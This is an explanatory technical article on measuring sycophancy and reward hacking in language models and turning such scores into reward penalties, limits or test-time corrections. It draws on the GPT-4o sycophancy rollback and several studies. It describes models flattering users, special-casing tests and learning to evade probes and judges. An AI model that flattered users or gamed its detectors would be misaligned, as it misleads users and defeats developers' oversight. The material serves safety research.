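# Turning a behavioural test finding into a reward term, a constraint or a test-time correction

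## What a task score misses, and the ways to act on it

Developers train and judge language models on scores, such as the share of unit tests a program passes or the share of users who approve of an answer. Testing often reveals behaviour that these scores do not measure, such as flattering people, inventing facts, or getting code past its tests without solving the problem. Developers can turn such a finding into a number and use that number in training or to correct the model's output as it runs. Most of the training methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

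A well-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

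That is a company's early diagnosis of its own product, and no published experiment separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, also report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

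Before release, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Users preferred the responses of the candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in its praise. But OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, so the team had only its impression to set against the favourable results, and OpenAI released HH. Such a test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

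Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) as a stopgap. On Monday it began a full rollback to a version from late March, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore undid the latest increase in sycophancy but left an unknown amount in place. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT, with one brief interruption, until February 2026. OpenAI retired it partly because officials found its potential for harm hard to contain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

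A *task metric* is the score on which developers train or judge a system. In the sycophancy case, it was user approval, along with the maths and coding results. A *behavioural property* is a feature of how the system acts that the task metric does not measure, in this case sycophancy. A *behaviour score*, written *d*, is a number that measures the property in one response, one episode or a whole model. For sycophancy, *d* might be 1 when a response endorses a user's false claim and 0 when it does not, and the model's score would be the average over a thousand such prompts. The *detector* is whatever produces *d*. It can be a written rule, a second language model that grades the output, a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activations, or a human rater. OpenAI's tone team played this role but did not produce a number. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the designer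 wants, such as a thumbs-up as a stand-in for having helped someone.

### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(y|x). The rule π is the *policy*. In reinforcement learning the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In its simplest form the adjustment follows the gradient

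$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\right],$$

where *R* is the reward and *J* its average. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step, so for chat models *R* usually comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

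Training normally includes a brake as well. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy π_ref, and subtracts a charge for moving away from it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

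KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy puts probability on responses that were unlikely under the old one. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives one reason for using it, which is that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

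The problem has an exact solution, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(R(x,y)/β). Suppose that when a user is mistaken, the reference model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time, and that the reward model gives 1.0 to agreement and 0.5 to correction. The share of agreeing responses then rises whatever the penalty weight β, though it rises less when β is larger: to 41% with β = 1, 54% with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 0.1.

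Whether training increases or decreases a behaviour depends on whether the behaviour correlates positively or negatively with reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under weak optimisation, the average of any behaviour score d changes by approximately Cov(d, R)/β, where the covariance is over the reference model's own responses. In the example with β = 1, this approximation gives a rise of 10.5 percentage points, and the exact rise is 11.4. Training will therefore change a property that nobody scores if it correlates with the reward.

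To measure how often this happens, they took a set of factual questions in which the user suggests or presses a wrong view. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses earned higher rewards on average. Choosing the highest-reward response out of several raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others. The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, but the exceptions are too common to count as noise. The model was instructed to agree or to correct, so the share may differ for responses that models write without such instructions.

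### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose reward falls as visible clutter increases, and which could learn to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea formally. Training uses a proxy in place of the true objective *r\**, which nobody can compute, and hacking occurs when optimisation makes the policy more likely to produce responses that raise the proxy while lowering *r\**. The proxy and *r\** tend to rise together early in training, but under stronger optimisation the policy reaches unusual responses on which the proxy was never accurate. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which dates back to the economist Charles Goodhart in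 1975 and is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent this, but the evidence is discouraging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained a policy on a proxy of a "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. At a given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty increased the proxy score with no measurable improvement in the gold score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a grading model with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and a stronger grader found similar reward hacking at every weight. Both experiments use a model as the final judge, so neither measures human opinion directly, but their results agree across very different setups.

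The invented example suggests why. Moving from 30% to 54% agreement raises the reward by 0.12 but produces a divergence of only 0.12, so at β = 0.5 the penalty is just 0.06. The penalty depends on the size of the divergence, whatever behaviour changes, and a model can become much more sycophantic with little divergence. Raising β also holds back the changes that the developer wants. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any constraint often ends in incoherent text, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects do omit the penalty. A developer who objects to one particular behaviour needs something that refers to that behaviour.

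### Three routes

The main ways to use a behaviour score *d* are as a reward term, a constraint or a test-time correction. The first two normally keep the KL penalty as well.

| Route | In one line | What it needs | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | maximise the average of R − λd | a detector fast enough to score every training response; a choice of λ | during reinforcement learning |
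| Limit | maximise the average of R, subject to an average d of at most ε | the same detector, on a scale where ε means something; an algorithm that enforces the limit | during reinforcement learning |
| Test-time correction | leave the weights alone and change what the model samples or what the developer releases | a detector that runs beside the model, or a changed instruction; often more computation per answer | any time after training, including after release |

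The *penalty weight* λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of *d*. In the example, λ = 0.5 exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing, so the share of agreeing responses stays at 30% whatever the value of β. With a smaller λ, agreement still rises, but by less than it would without the penalty. With a larger λ, it falls below 30%. OpenAI later used a penalty with GPT-5, whose training reward included a sycophancy score. In the example, 0.5 was easy to find only because the rewards are stated. In a real reward model, the advantage of agreeing differs from prompt to prompt, and λ has no natural unit.

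Setting a limit replaces that choice with one that people can discuss. The developer decides, say, that the model may agree with at most 10% of false claims, and the algorithm looks for the λ that meets this limit (about 1.17 in the example, with β = 0.5). The search has no solution if no policy can meet the limit. A limit on an average also permits bad individual responses, as long as there are few enough of them.

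Test-time correction works on the finished model. If that model agrees with mistaken users 54% of the time, the developer can draw four responses and release one that the detector does not flag. Assuming independent draws and a detector that makes no errors, all four responses agree with the mistaken user in about 8% of cases. Sampling takes four times as much compute, but the developer avoids retraining. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out that retraining is expensive and may have to be repeated for each application, user population or change in safety requirements. Changing a system prompt takes even less work, which is why OpenAI could do it on a Sunday night.

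The routes are more closely related than they appear in the table. Chittepu and colleagues begin with a limit on average harmfulness, derive the corresponding λ from a small set of prompts, and then use R − λd to choose among a frozen model's responses. Picking the best of several complete responses did better than the other test-time methods they tried, and came near the results of models fine-tuned for the same trade-off. An intermediate use of *d* is to drop flagged samples from the training data, which changes the weights without rewarding the model for a low *d*.

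### The new score is a proxy too

Each of these routes makes *d* a target, so Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to the thumbs-up. The developer wants a model that tells people when they are wrong, but *d* is only a detector's score for a piece of text. Shapira and colleagues, who recommend an agreement penalty, acknowledge that users often imply their views without stating them, that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that optimising against any practical detector risks exploiting its systematic errors. Wang and colleagues distinguish sycophancy in phrases ("you're right that...") from sycophancy in the choice of arguments, where a response supports the user's belief and leaves out the evidence against it. A detector based on the phrases would stop registering sycophancy once they were gone, even if the arguments stayed one-sided. Leaving the weights unchanged offers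 only partial protection, because choosing the best-scoring of many responses also selects for the detector's mistakes, and more so as the number of responses grows.

In practice, a developer therefore measures the behaviour, chooses a route, applies it, looks for signs that the model is gaming the score, and checks the result. OpenAI was missing the first step in April 2025. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. The last step needs a measure that had no influence on training, because *d* would fall whether the model had stopped flattering people or had only learned to flatter them in ways the detector misses.

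## Making the observed behaviour into a score that training can use

Sycophancy covers several behaviours that can move in opposite directions, so anyone scoring it has to decide first which behaviour counts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three published benchmarks on open models at successive stages of training. In one of them, SycEval, the model answers a maths or medical question with a known answer, and a simulated user then objects, first with a simple denial and eventually with citations. *Regressive* sycophancy is the rate at which the model gives up a correct answer. *Progressive* sycophancy is the rate at which it replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and Yang and colleagues leave it out of their score because it is not clearly an error.

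Another benchmark describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to pick one of two positions on a question in politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's beliefs, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT covers personal advice, which has no answer key, so a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) marks whether a reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise without challenging it.

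| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Mirrors the user's opinion | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

The arrows run from the base model, which has only learned to continue text, to the finished one. All three models became firmer about facts but more agreeable about opinions and personal matters, so a developer who tracked only the first column would have reported progress. The starting figures are rough because base models often write malformed replies. But the models already had at least 85% of their final sycophancy scores before any preference training, which is a reason to start measuring well before reinforcement learning.

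### Scores that reward stubbornness

Suppose the behaviour score *d* is 1 when the model abandons a correct answer after an objection and 0 otherwise. A model that never changes its answers, even wrong ones, then gets a perfect score of 0.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put numbers on what such a score leaves out. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, met every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and counted changes in both directions. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The objection then changes accuracy by

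$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B had an initial accuracy of *a* = 0.66, abandoned right answers at a rate of *k* = 0.136 and repaired wrong ones at a rate of *c* = 0.432. Repairs added 14.7 percentage points to accuracy and abandoned answers removed 9.0, for a net gain of 5.7. With at most 96 tokens, the same model abandoned fewer right answers (8.4%) but repaired only 12.3% of the wrong ones, and accuracy fell slightly. The short replies still look better on the one-sided score because it counts only abandoned right answers.

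Lee also tried to remove the caving directly by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. At one setting, caving fell from 6.1% to zero and accuracy did not change, but repairs also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning in that test, and it may be easier to reduce caving without reducing repairs when the model can reason first.

Training produces the same trade-off, though less uniformly. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, fine-tuned four open models on pairs of responses in which the better one keeps a correct answer under pressure that comes without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the training made Llama-3.1-8B give in to pressure 32.9 points less often, but also made it 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown a reference note with the evidence. On a dataset of questions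 about obscure people and things, the same training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and improved correction by about 10 points. Adding examples of justified correction to the training data restored most of the lost correction on the fact-checking dataset, but each of the four models still had at least one dataset on which resistance to pressure and correction did not improve together.

The effect also appears in comparisons of current commercial models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. The suggestion was correct in half of the cases. Opus 5 might just be more confident in its answers, so they also tested each model with and without system prompts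 that discourage sycophancy. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they lowered adoption from both kinds of source, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models).

The remedy is to test each question in paired versions, one where the model should keep its answer and one where it should change it. The benchmark in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) fixes the target answer for every version in advance. Unsupported pressure doesn't change the target, but a supporting passage does. Sycophancy means giving the user's answer when the target differs, and stubbornness means repeating the original answer when the target has changed. The passages are deliberately counterfactual, so a model that rejects a false passage counts as stubborn, which some developers will not want.

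A simple two-sided score for such a pair is

$$d = \tfrac12\,[\text{yields to bare pressure}] + \tfrac12\,[\text{ignores good evidence}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. A model that never moves scores 0.5, and so does one that always gives in. Only a model that tells the two situations apart gets near zero. If Lee's unrepaired answers stand in for ignored evidence, the steering that abolished caving makes this score slightly worse, from 0.46 to 0.49. (They are a generous stand-in, since Lee's objection contained no evidence.)

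Real conversations do not come in labelled pairs, so the detector has to determine whether agreement was warranted. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a judge that first labels the user's claim, for instance as valid, contested or refuted, and then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags a response that fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The judge also classes a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback but does not flag it, so a model that disputed everything would never be flagged. A developer training on this judge would have to penalise inappropriate pushback as well as failures to challenge.

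### Rules, probes, judges and people

| Detector | Cost per response | Smallest unit it can score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | almost nothing | a token | mistakes wording for behaviour |
| Probe | little, if the activations are already at hand | a token | reads something that accompanies the behaviour |
| Judge model | at least one more model run | usually a claim or a response | follows the slant of its instructions |
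| Human rater | highest, and slow | usually a response or a whole episode | misses errors; varies with who rates and what they are asked |

A rule works well when the behaviour leaves an unambiguous trace, such as a deleted test file, but it does worse with prose. In Lee's pilot runs, a program that extracted the answer letter from the text frequently picked up options that the model had only mentioned while reasoning, so Lee used the model's probabilities for the four letters instead. Searching for concessions such as "You're right" would also have failed, because OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with one but gave up only about 20% of its correct answers.

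Yang and colleagues built a very simple *probe*, the kind of detector that reads a model's internal activations. They took 450 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to choose A or B, and recorded the activations **a** at the answer letter, once for the agreeing letter and once for the other. The average difference is a direction,

$$\mathbf v = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf a(p_i,\text{agree})-\mathbf a(p_i,\text{disagree})\right],$$

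and the score of a new text is how far its average activation lies along **v**. A direction can separate two sets of examples without having anything to do with how the model behaves, so they added it to the activations while each model answered 20 fresh prompts. Sycophancy, graded from 0 to 100 by a judge model, rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3 it hardly moved, which they put down to their rule for choosing a layer.

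A probe scores every token, so the scores have to be combined into one for the whole reply. If ten tokens of flattery in a 200-token reply score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.05 and the maximum is 1. Doubling the reply's length with neutral text halves the mean without removing any flattery. This padding doesn't change the sum, but if the probe is noisy, using the sum penalises replies for being long. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the choice of how to combine the scores affects how easily a model can evade the probe.

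Judge models can follow an argument, so they are the natural choice for scoring properties like one-sidedness. However, the wording of a judge's instructions also affects the behaviour of the model trained against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement, then trained Llama 3.2 3B against judges told to emphasise or suppress them. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

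Human raters are the usual standard for checking other scoring methods, but their verdicts depend on the setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when replies addressed refuted moral or interpersonal claims, users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by a margin of 23 percentage points. In a dataset with annotators from five countries, collected to study differences in values, the margin was −2 points. A developer who only asks raters which reply they prefer may therefore get a score that rewards sycophancy instead of penalising it.

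### Rare behaviours and false alarms

A detector can be accurate on a balanced test set and still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose that 2% of responses have the property, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 responses, 20 have the property and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are correct. This share is the detector's *precision*, and in general

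$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,h}{b\,h+(1-b)\,f},$$

where *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of true cases caught and *f* the share of other responses wrongly flagged. When the behaviour is rare, *f* matters most. A detector that catches only 60% of cases but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest has a precision of 71%.

The effect on a penalty depends on which responses trigger the false alarms. If the false alarms are random, a penalty of weight λ lowers the reward for a sycophantic response by 0.9λ on average and for any other response by 0.05λ. The difference is 0.85λ, so a λ of 0.59 has the same average effect as 0.5 with a perfect detector. The 49 undeserved penalties make training noisier but do not bias it.

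False alarms are rarely random, though. Suppose the 1,000 responses all answer the same prompt, 245 of them are accurate but warmly worded, and all 49 false alarms fall on these. The covariance rule from the previous section (a property changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with the reward) predicts that the penalty will at first remove about twice as many warm, accurate responses as sycophantic ones. Sycophancy still falls faster relative to its starting level, but the penalty also makes the model colder, which was not intended.

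Precision also falls as training makes the behaviour rarer. Once the behaviour is down to 0.5% of responses, only about 8% of the same detector's flags are correct, and nearly all of the remaining penalty falls on responses that don't show the behaviour. The raw flag rate overstates how common the behaviour is. It is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and it would still be 5% if the behaviour disappeared. A model could meet a 3% limit on the flag rate only by also avoiding whatever triggers the false alarms.

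### Containing a property and depending on it

So far, the score has described what a response contains, but some findings are about why the model gave it. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, separate *expression*, meaning that the output or the activations contain a concept, from *reliance*, meaning that the decision would change if the concept changed. In their example of a model that screens résumés, an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender but not whether the model's score depends on it. A model can also rely on a concept without expressing it in its answer, as it must when it refuses a harmful request because it recognises the harm.

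Rules, judges and human raters, given a single response, see only what its text expresses. A probe sees what the activations express, and this is easy to overread, since a model may represent gender without using it. To measure reliance, Fel and colleagues split the model at one layer, into a part that produces an activation **z** and a part that turns **z** into a score *s*. They find a direction **v** (of length 1) along which the activations change with gender, take that component out and see how far the score moves:

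$$\nu = s(\mathbf z) - s\big(\mathbf z-\langle\mathbf z,\mathbf v\rangle\mathbf v\big).$$

If the score is linear, *s* = ⟨**w**, **z**⟩ + *b*, then ν = ⟨**w**, **v**⟩⟨**z**, **v**⟩. When the weights **w** are orthogonal to the gender direction **v**, ν is zero for every applicant, even if **z** clearly encodes gender. Another version replaces the applicant's gender component with that of a different applicant. The average of ν² can serve as the behaviour score, but its reliability depends on how well **v** captures gender.

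A model can encode a feature without using it, as an experiment with bird photographs shows. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water, then tested it on all four combinations. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination was 51.6%, close to chance. When training penalised reliance on the background at the model's last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%. Under some of these penalties, the original background direction still identified the background almost perfectly, so a probe would have detected the background both in the model that used it and in the model that had stopped using it.

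Fel and colleagues argue that only the model's own computation can settle a question of reliance, and a judge reading one transcript indeed cannot settle it. A developer without access to the activations can, however, run the model twice with one thing changed in the prompt and compare the results. For sycophancy, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a plain question with the same question preceded by a remark that the user likes a particular wrong answer. If the answer changes to match the remark, it depends on the user's view. For résumés, the test is to change only the gender, which is difficult because first names, sports clubs and career breaks can also indicate it. The comparison also doubles the number of model runs and requires prompts prepared in pairs.

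### Checks before training

The usual first check is whether the grader agrees with people. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a language model with web access as a grader to find factual errors in responses, and had people independently assess the claims it extracted. The grader and the humans agreed 75% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI examined the disagreements, found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the humans did, and took this as support for using it. That finding rests on OpenAI's own reading of the disputed cases, but disagreement with a human label is not always the grader's mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report about 92% agreement between their judge and the majority verdict of three co-authors on 299 responses.

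Such percentages are hard to interpret alone. If 90% of claims are true, a grader that approves everything will agree with careful raters 90% of the time. A developer needs the two rates from the base-rate example, the share of real cases of the behaviour that the grader catches and the share of other responses that it wrongly flags, measured on the kind of text the model will produce. Even these rates are provisional, because a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works during training.

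Perturbation tests look for weaknesses that training could exploit. They edit a response whose score is known and check whether the new score makes sense. *Judge Reliability Harness* generates some edits that preserve the response's meaning, which should leave the score unchanged, and others that alter the meaning and should change the score. In preliminary trials with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was reliable throughout. *RubricRobustness* damages answers that a grader has already scored, by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text, to test whether the grader detects the damage.

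An *evaluator stress test* applies the same idea to improvements in the score. Say a model's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training. The tester strips the headings and bullet points from the new responses, checks that their meaning hasn't changed, and scores them again. If the average drops to 0.55, most of the gain came from formatting.

Researchers have tried such a test on 1,200 language-model outputs that people had annotated, covering four tasks and two judges. When the test reported gaming, it was right 74% of the time (its precision), and it found 79% of all the gaming. On 2,156 episodes from 15 simpler reinforcement-learning environments, where gaming includes exploiting bugs in simulated physics, the figures were 78% and 82%. The warnings came before output quality declined, so a developer could have acted on them. Precision would be lower in a training run where gaming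 was rarer than in the annotated sample.

The method carried over between the two settings, but each needed its own edits. For sycophancy, one useful edit deletes "you're absolutely right" from a response that still endorses a false claim, so *d* should stay high. Another adds the same phrase before a correction, so *d* should stay low.

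## Adding the behaviour score to the reward

The penalty, R − λd, is the most direct of the three routes. Researchers were adding terms to rewards long before language models, mostly to speed up learning, and a theorem from that work shows how a behaviour penalty must differ from those earlier terms.

### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

A system that earns a reward only at the end of a long task may never find it by trial and error. *Reward shaping* gives extra reward for progress along the way. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost no reward while heading back.

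Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the problem in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal. If each step back also carries an extra penalty of 3, the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

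Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general version. Give every state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add to each move from *s* to *s′* the reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of *T* steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

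$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The theorem also establishes that, without further assumptions about the environment, any addition that does not have this form may change which policy is best.

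The shaping still affects how fast the system learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect as starting the learner with better guesses about each action's future reward. Other designs get a similar guarantee by taking the bonus back. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives an agent in a simulated grid world a bonus for each relevant subtask, at most once per episode, and subtracts the bonuses from the final reward if the agent completes the whole task.

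This guarantee is an obstacle for a developer who wants to remove a behaviour. If the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, all responses to one prompt start from the same state, so potential-based shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount. In the earlier example, where agreeing with a mistaken user earned 1.0 and correcting them earned 0.5, a potential of 0.2 for the prompt would lower these to 0.8 and 0.3, and agreement would keep its advantage of 0.5. Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so shaping might still change the resulting model, but a developer could not rely on that. A behaviour penalty has to change which policy is best, so the theorem cannot guarantee that the task will not suffer.

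### Choosing the penalty weight

How much the task score falls depends on λ. Suppose training could produce any of three policies, which differ in task score and in how often they show the unwanted property.

| Policy | Task score | Rate of the property | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | **0.77** | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.75 | **0.71** | 0.46 |
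| C | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.59 | **0.54** |

The weight λ is the amount of task score that the developer will give up to lower the behaviour rate by one unit. Moving from A to B lowers the task score by 0.04 and the rate by 0.20, which is worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. Moving from B to C lowers the task score by a further 0.16 and the rate by a further 0.08, which is worthwhile only if λ exceeds 0.16/0.08 = 2. B therefore has the highest reward for every λ between 0.2 and 2.

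Because the range is wide, a developer aiming for 0.6 could be off by a factor of three in either direction and still get B. But the range depends on the alternatives, which nobody knows before training. It also depends on the scale of the rewards and on the detector. If task scores ran from 0 to 100, the bounds would be 20 and 200. With the detector from the earlier base-rate example, a penalty has only 0.85 of its nominal effect, so the bounds become about 0.24 and 2.35.

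Some policies do not have the highest total at any weight λ. A policy D with a task score of 0.66 and a rate of 0.06 lies between B and C on both measures, but it totals 0.54 at λ = 2, where B and C both total 0.56. B beats it at lower weights and C beats it at higher ones. A developer who wanted a rate of about 6% could raise λ in small steps and see the result jump from 10% to 2%. The practical approach is to train with several widely spaced weights and compare the outcomes, though each weight requires a separate training run. Some algorithms instead adjust λ during training to meet a stated limit.

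### Making cheating unprofitable

For behaviour that substitutes for doing the task, such as special-casing the tests of a programming problem, the necessary weight follows from a few measurable rates. Let an honest attempt succeed with probability *q* and then earn r_solve, while cheating always earns r_cheat. The detector flags a fraction *p* of cheating attempts and a fraction *f* of honest ones. On average an honest attempt earns q·r_solve − λf and a cheating one earns r_cheat − λp. Honesty pays better when

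$$\lambda>\frac{r_{\text{cheat}}-q\,r_{\text{solve}}}{p-f}.$$

With both rewards equal to 1, *q* = 0.35, *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the weight must exceed 0.65/0.8, or about 0.81. If the detector caught only half of the cheating, the weight would have to exceed about 1.63. If the detector flags cheating and honest work equally often, the denominator is zero and no penalty helps.

The solve rate *q* in the formula applies to a single problem. A model that solves 35% of problems overall may solve some almost always and others almost never, and cheating gains the most over honest attempts on those it cannot solve. When *q* is zero, λ must exceed 1.25 for cheating to earn less than honesty. If a developer sets λ = 0.9 based on the average solve rate, honesty will earn more on typical problems, but cheating will still earn more on any problem the model solves in fewer than 28% of its attempts. The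 formula also assumes that *p* stays constant, but training rewards the kinds of cheating the detector misses.

### How group normalisation changes the weight

In many current training runs, λ does not have the effect that these calculations suggest. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several responses to each prompt and replaces each reward by its *advantage*, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

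$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose that all four responses to a prompt solve the task and the detector flags one of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ. The average is 1 − λ/4, so the flagged response lies 3λ/4 below it, and the standard deviation is √3·λ/4. The advantage of the flagged response is −3/√3, or −1.73, and λ has cancelled. A weight of 0.01 pushes the model away from this response as hard as a weight of 1. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by the number of samples, as in *Dr. MAS* (2026). Dividing by one fewer gives −1.5, again for every λ.)

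The weight λ does matter when the responses also differ in whether they solve the task. Suppose two solve it, two fail, and the detector flags one of the solvers. The flagged solver's advantage then depends on λ as follows.

| λ | All four solve, one flagged | Two solve, one of them flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.73 | +0.99 |
| 0.1 | −1.73 | +0.89 |
| 0.5 | −1.73 | +0.30 |
| 1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

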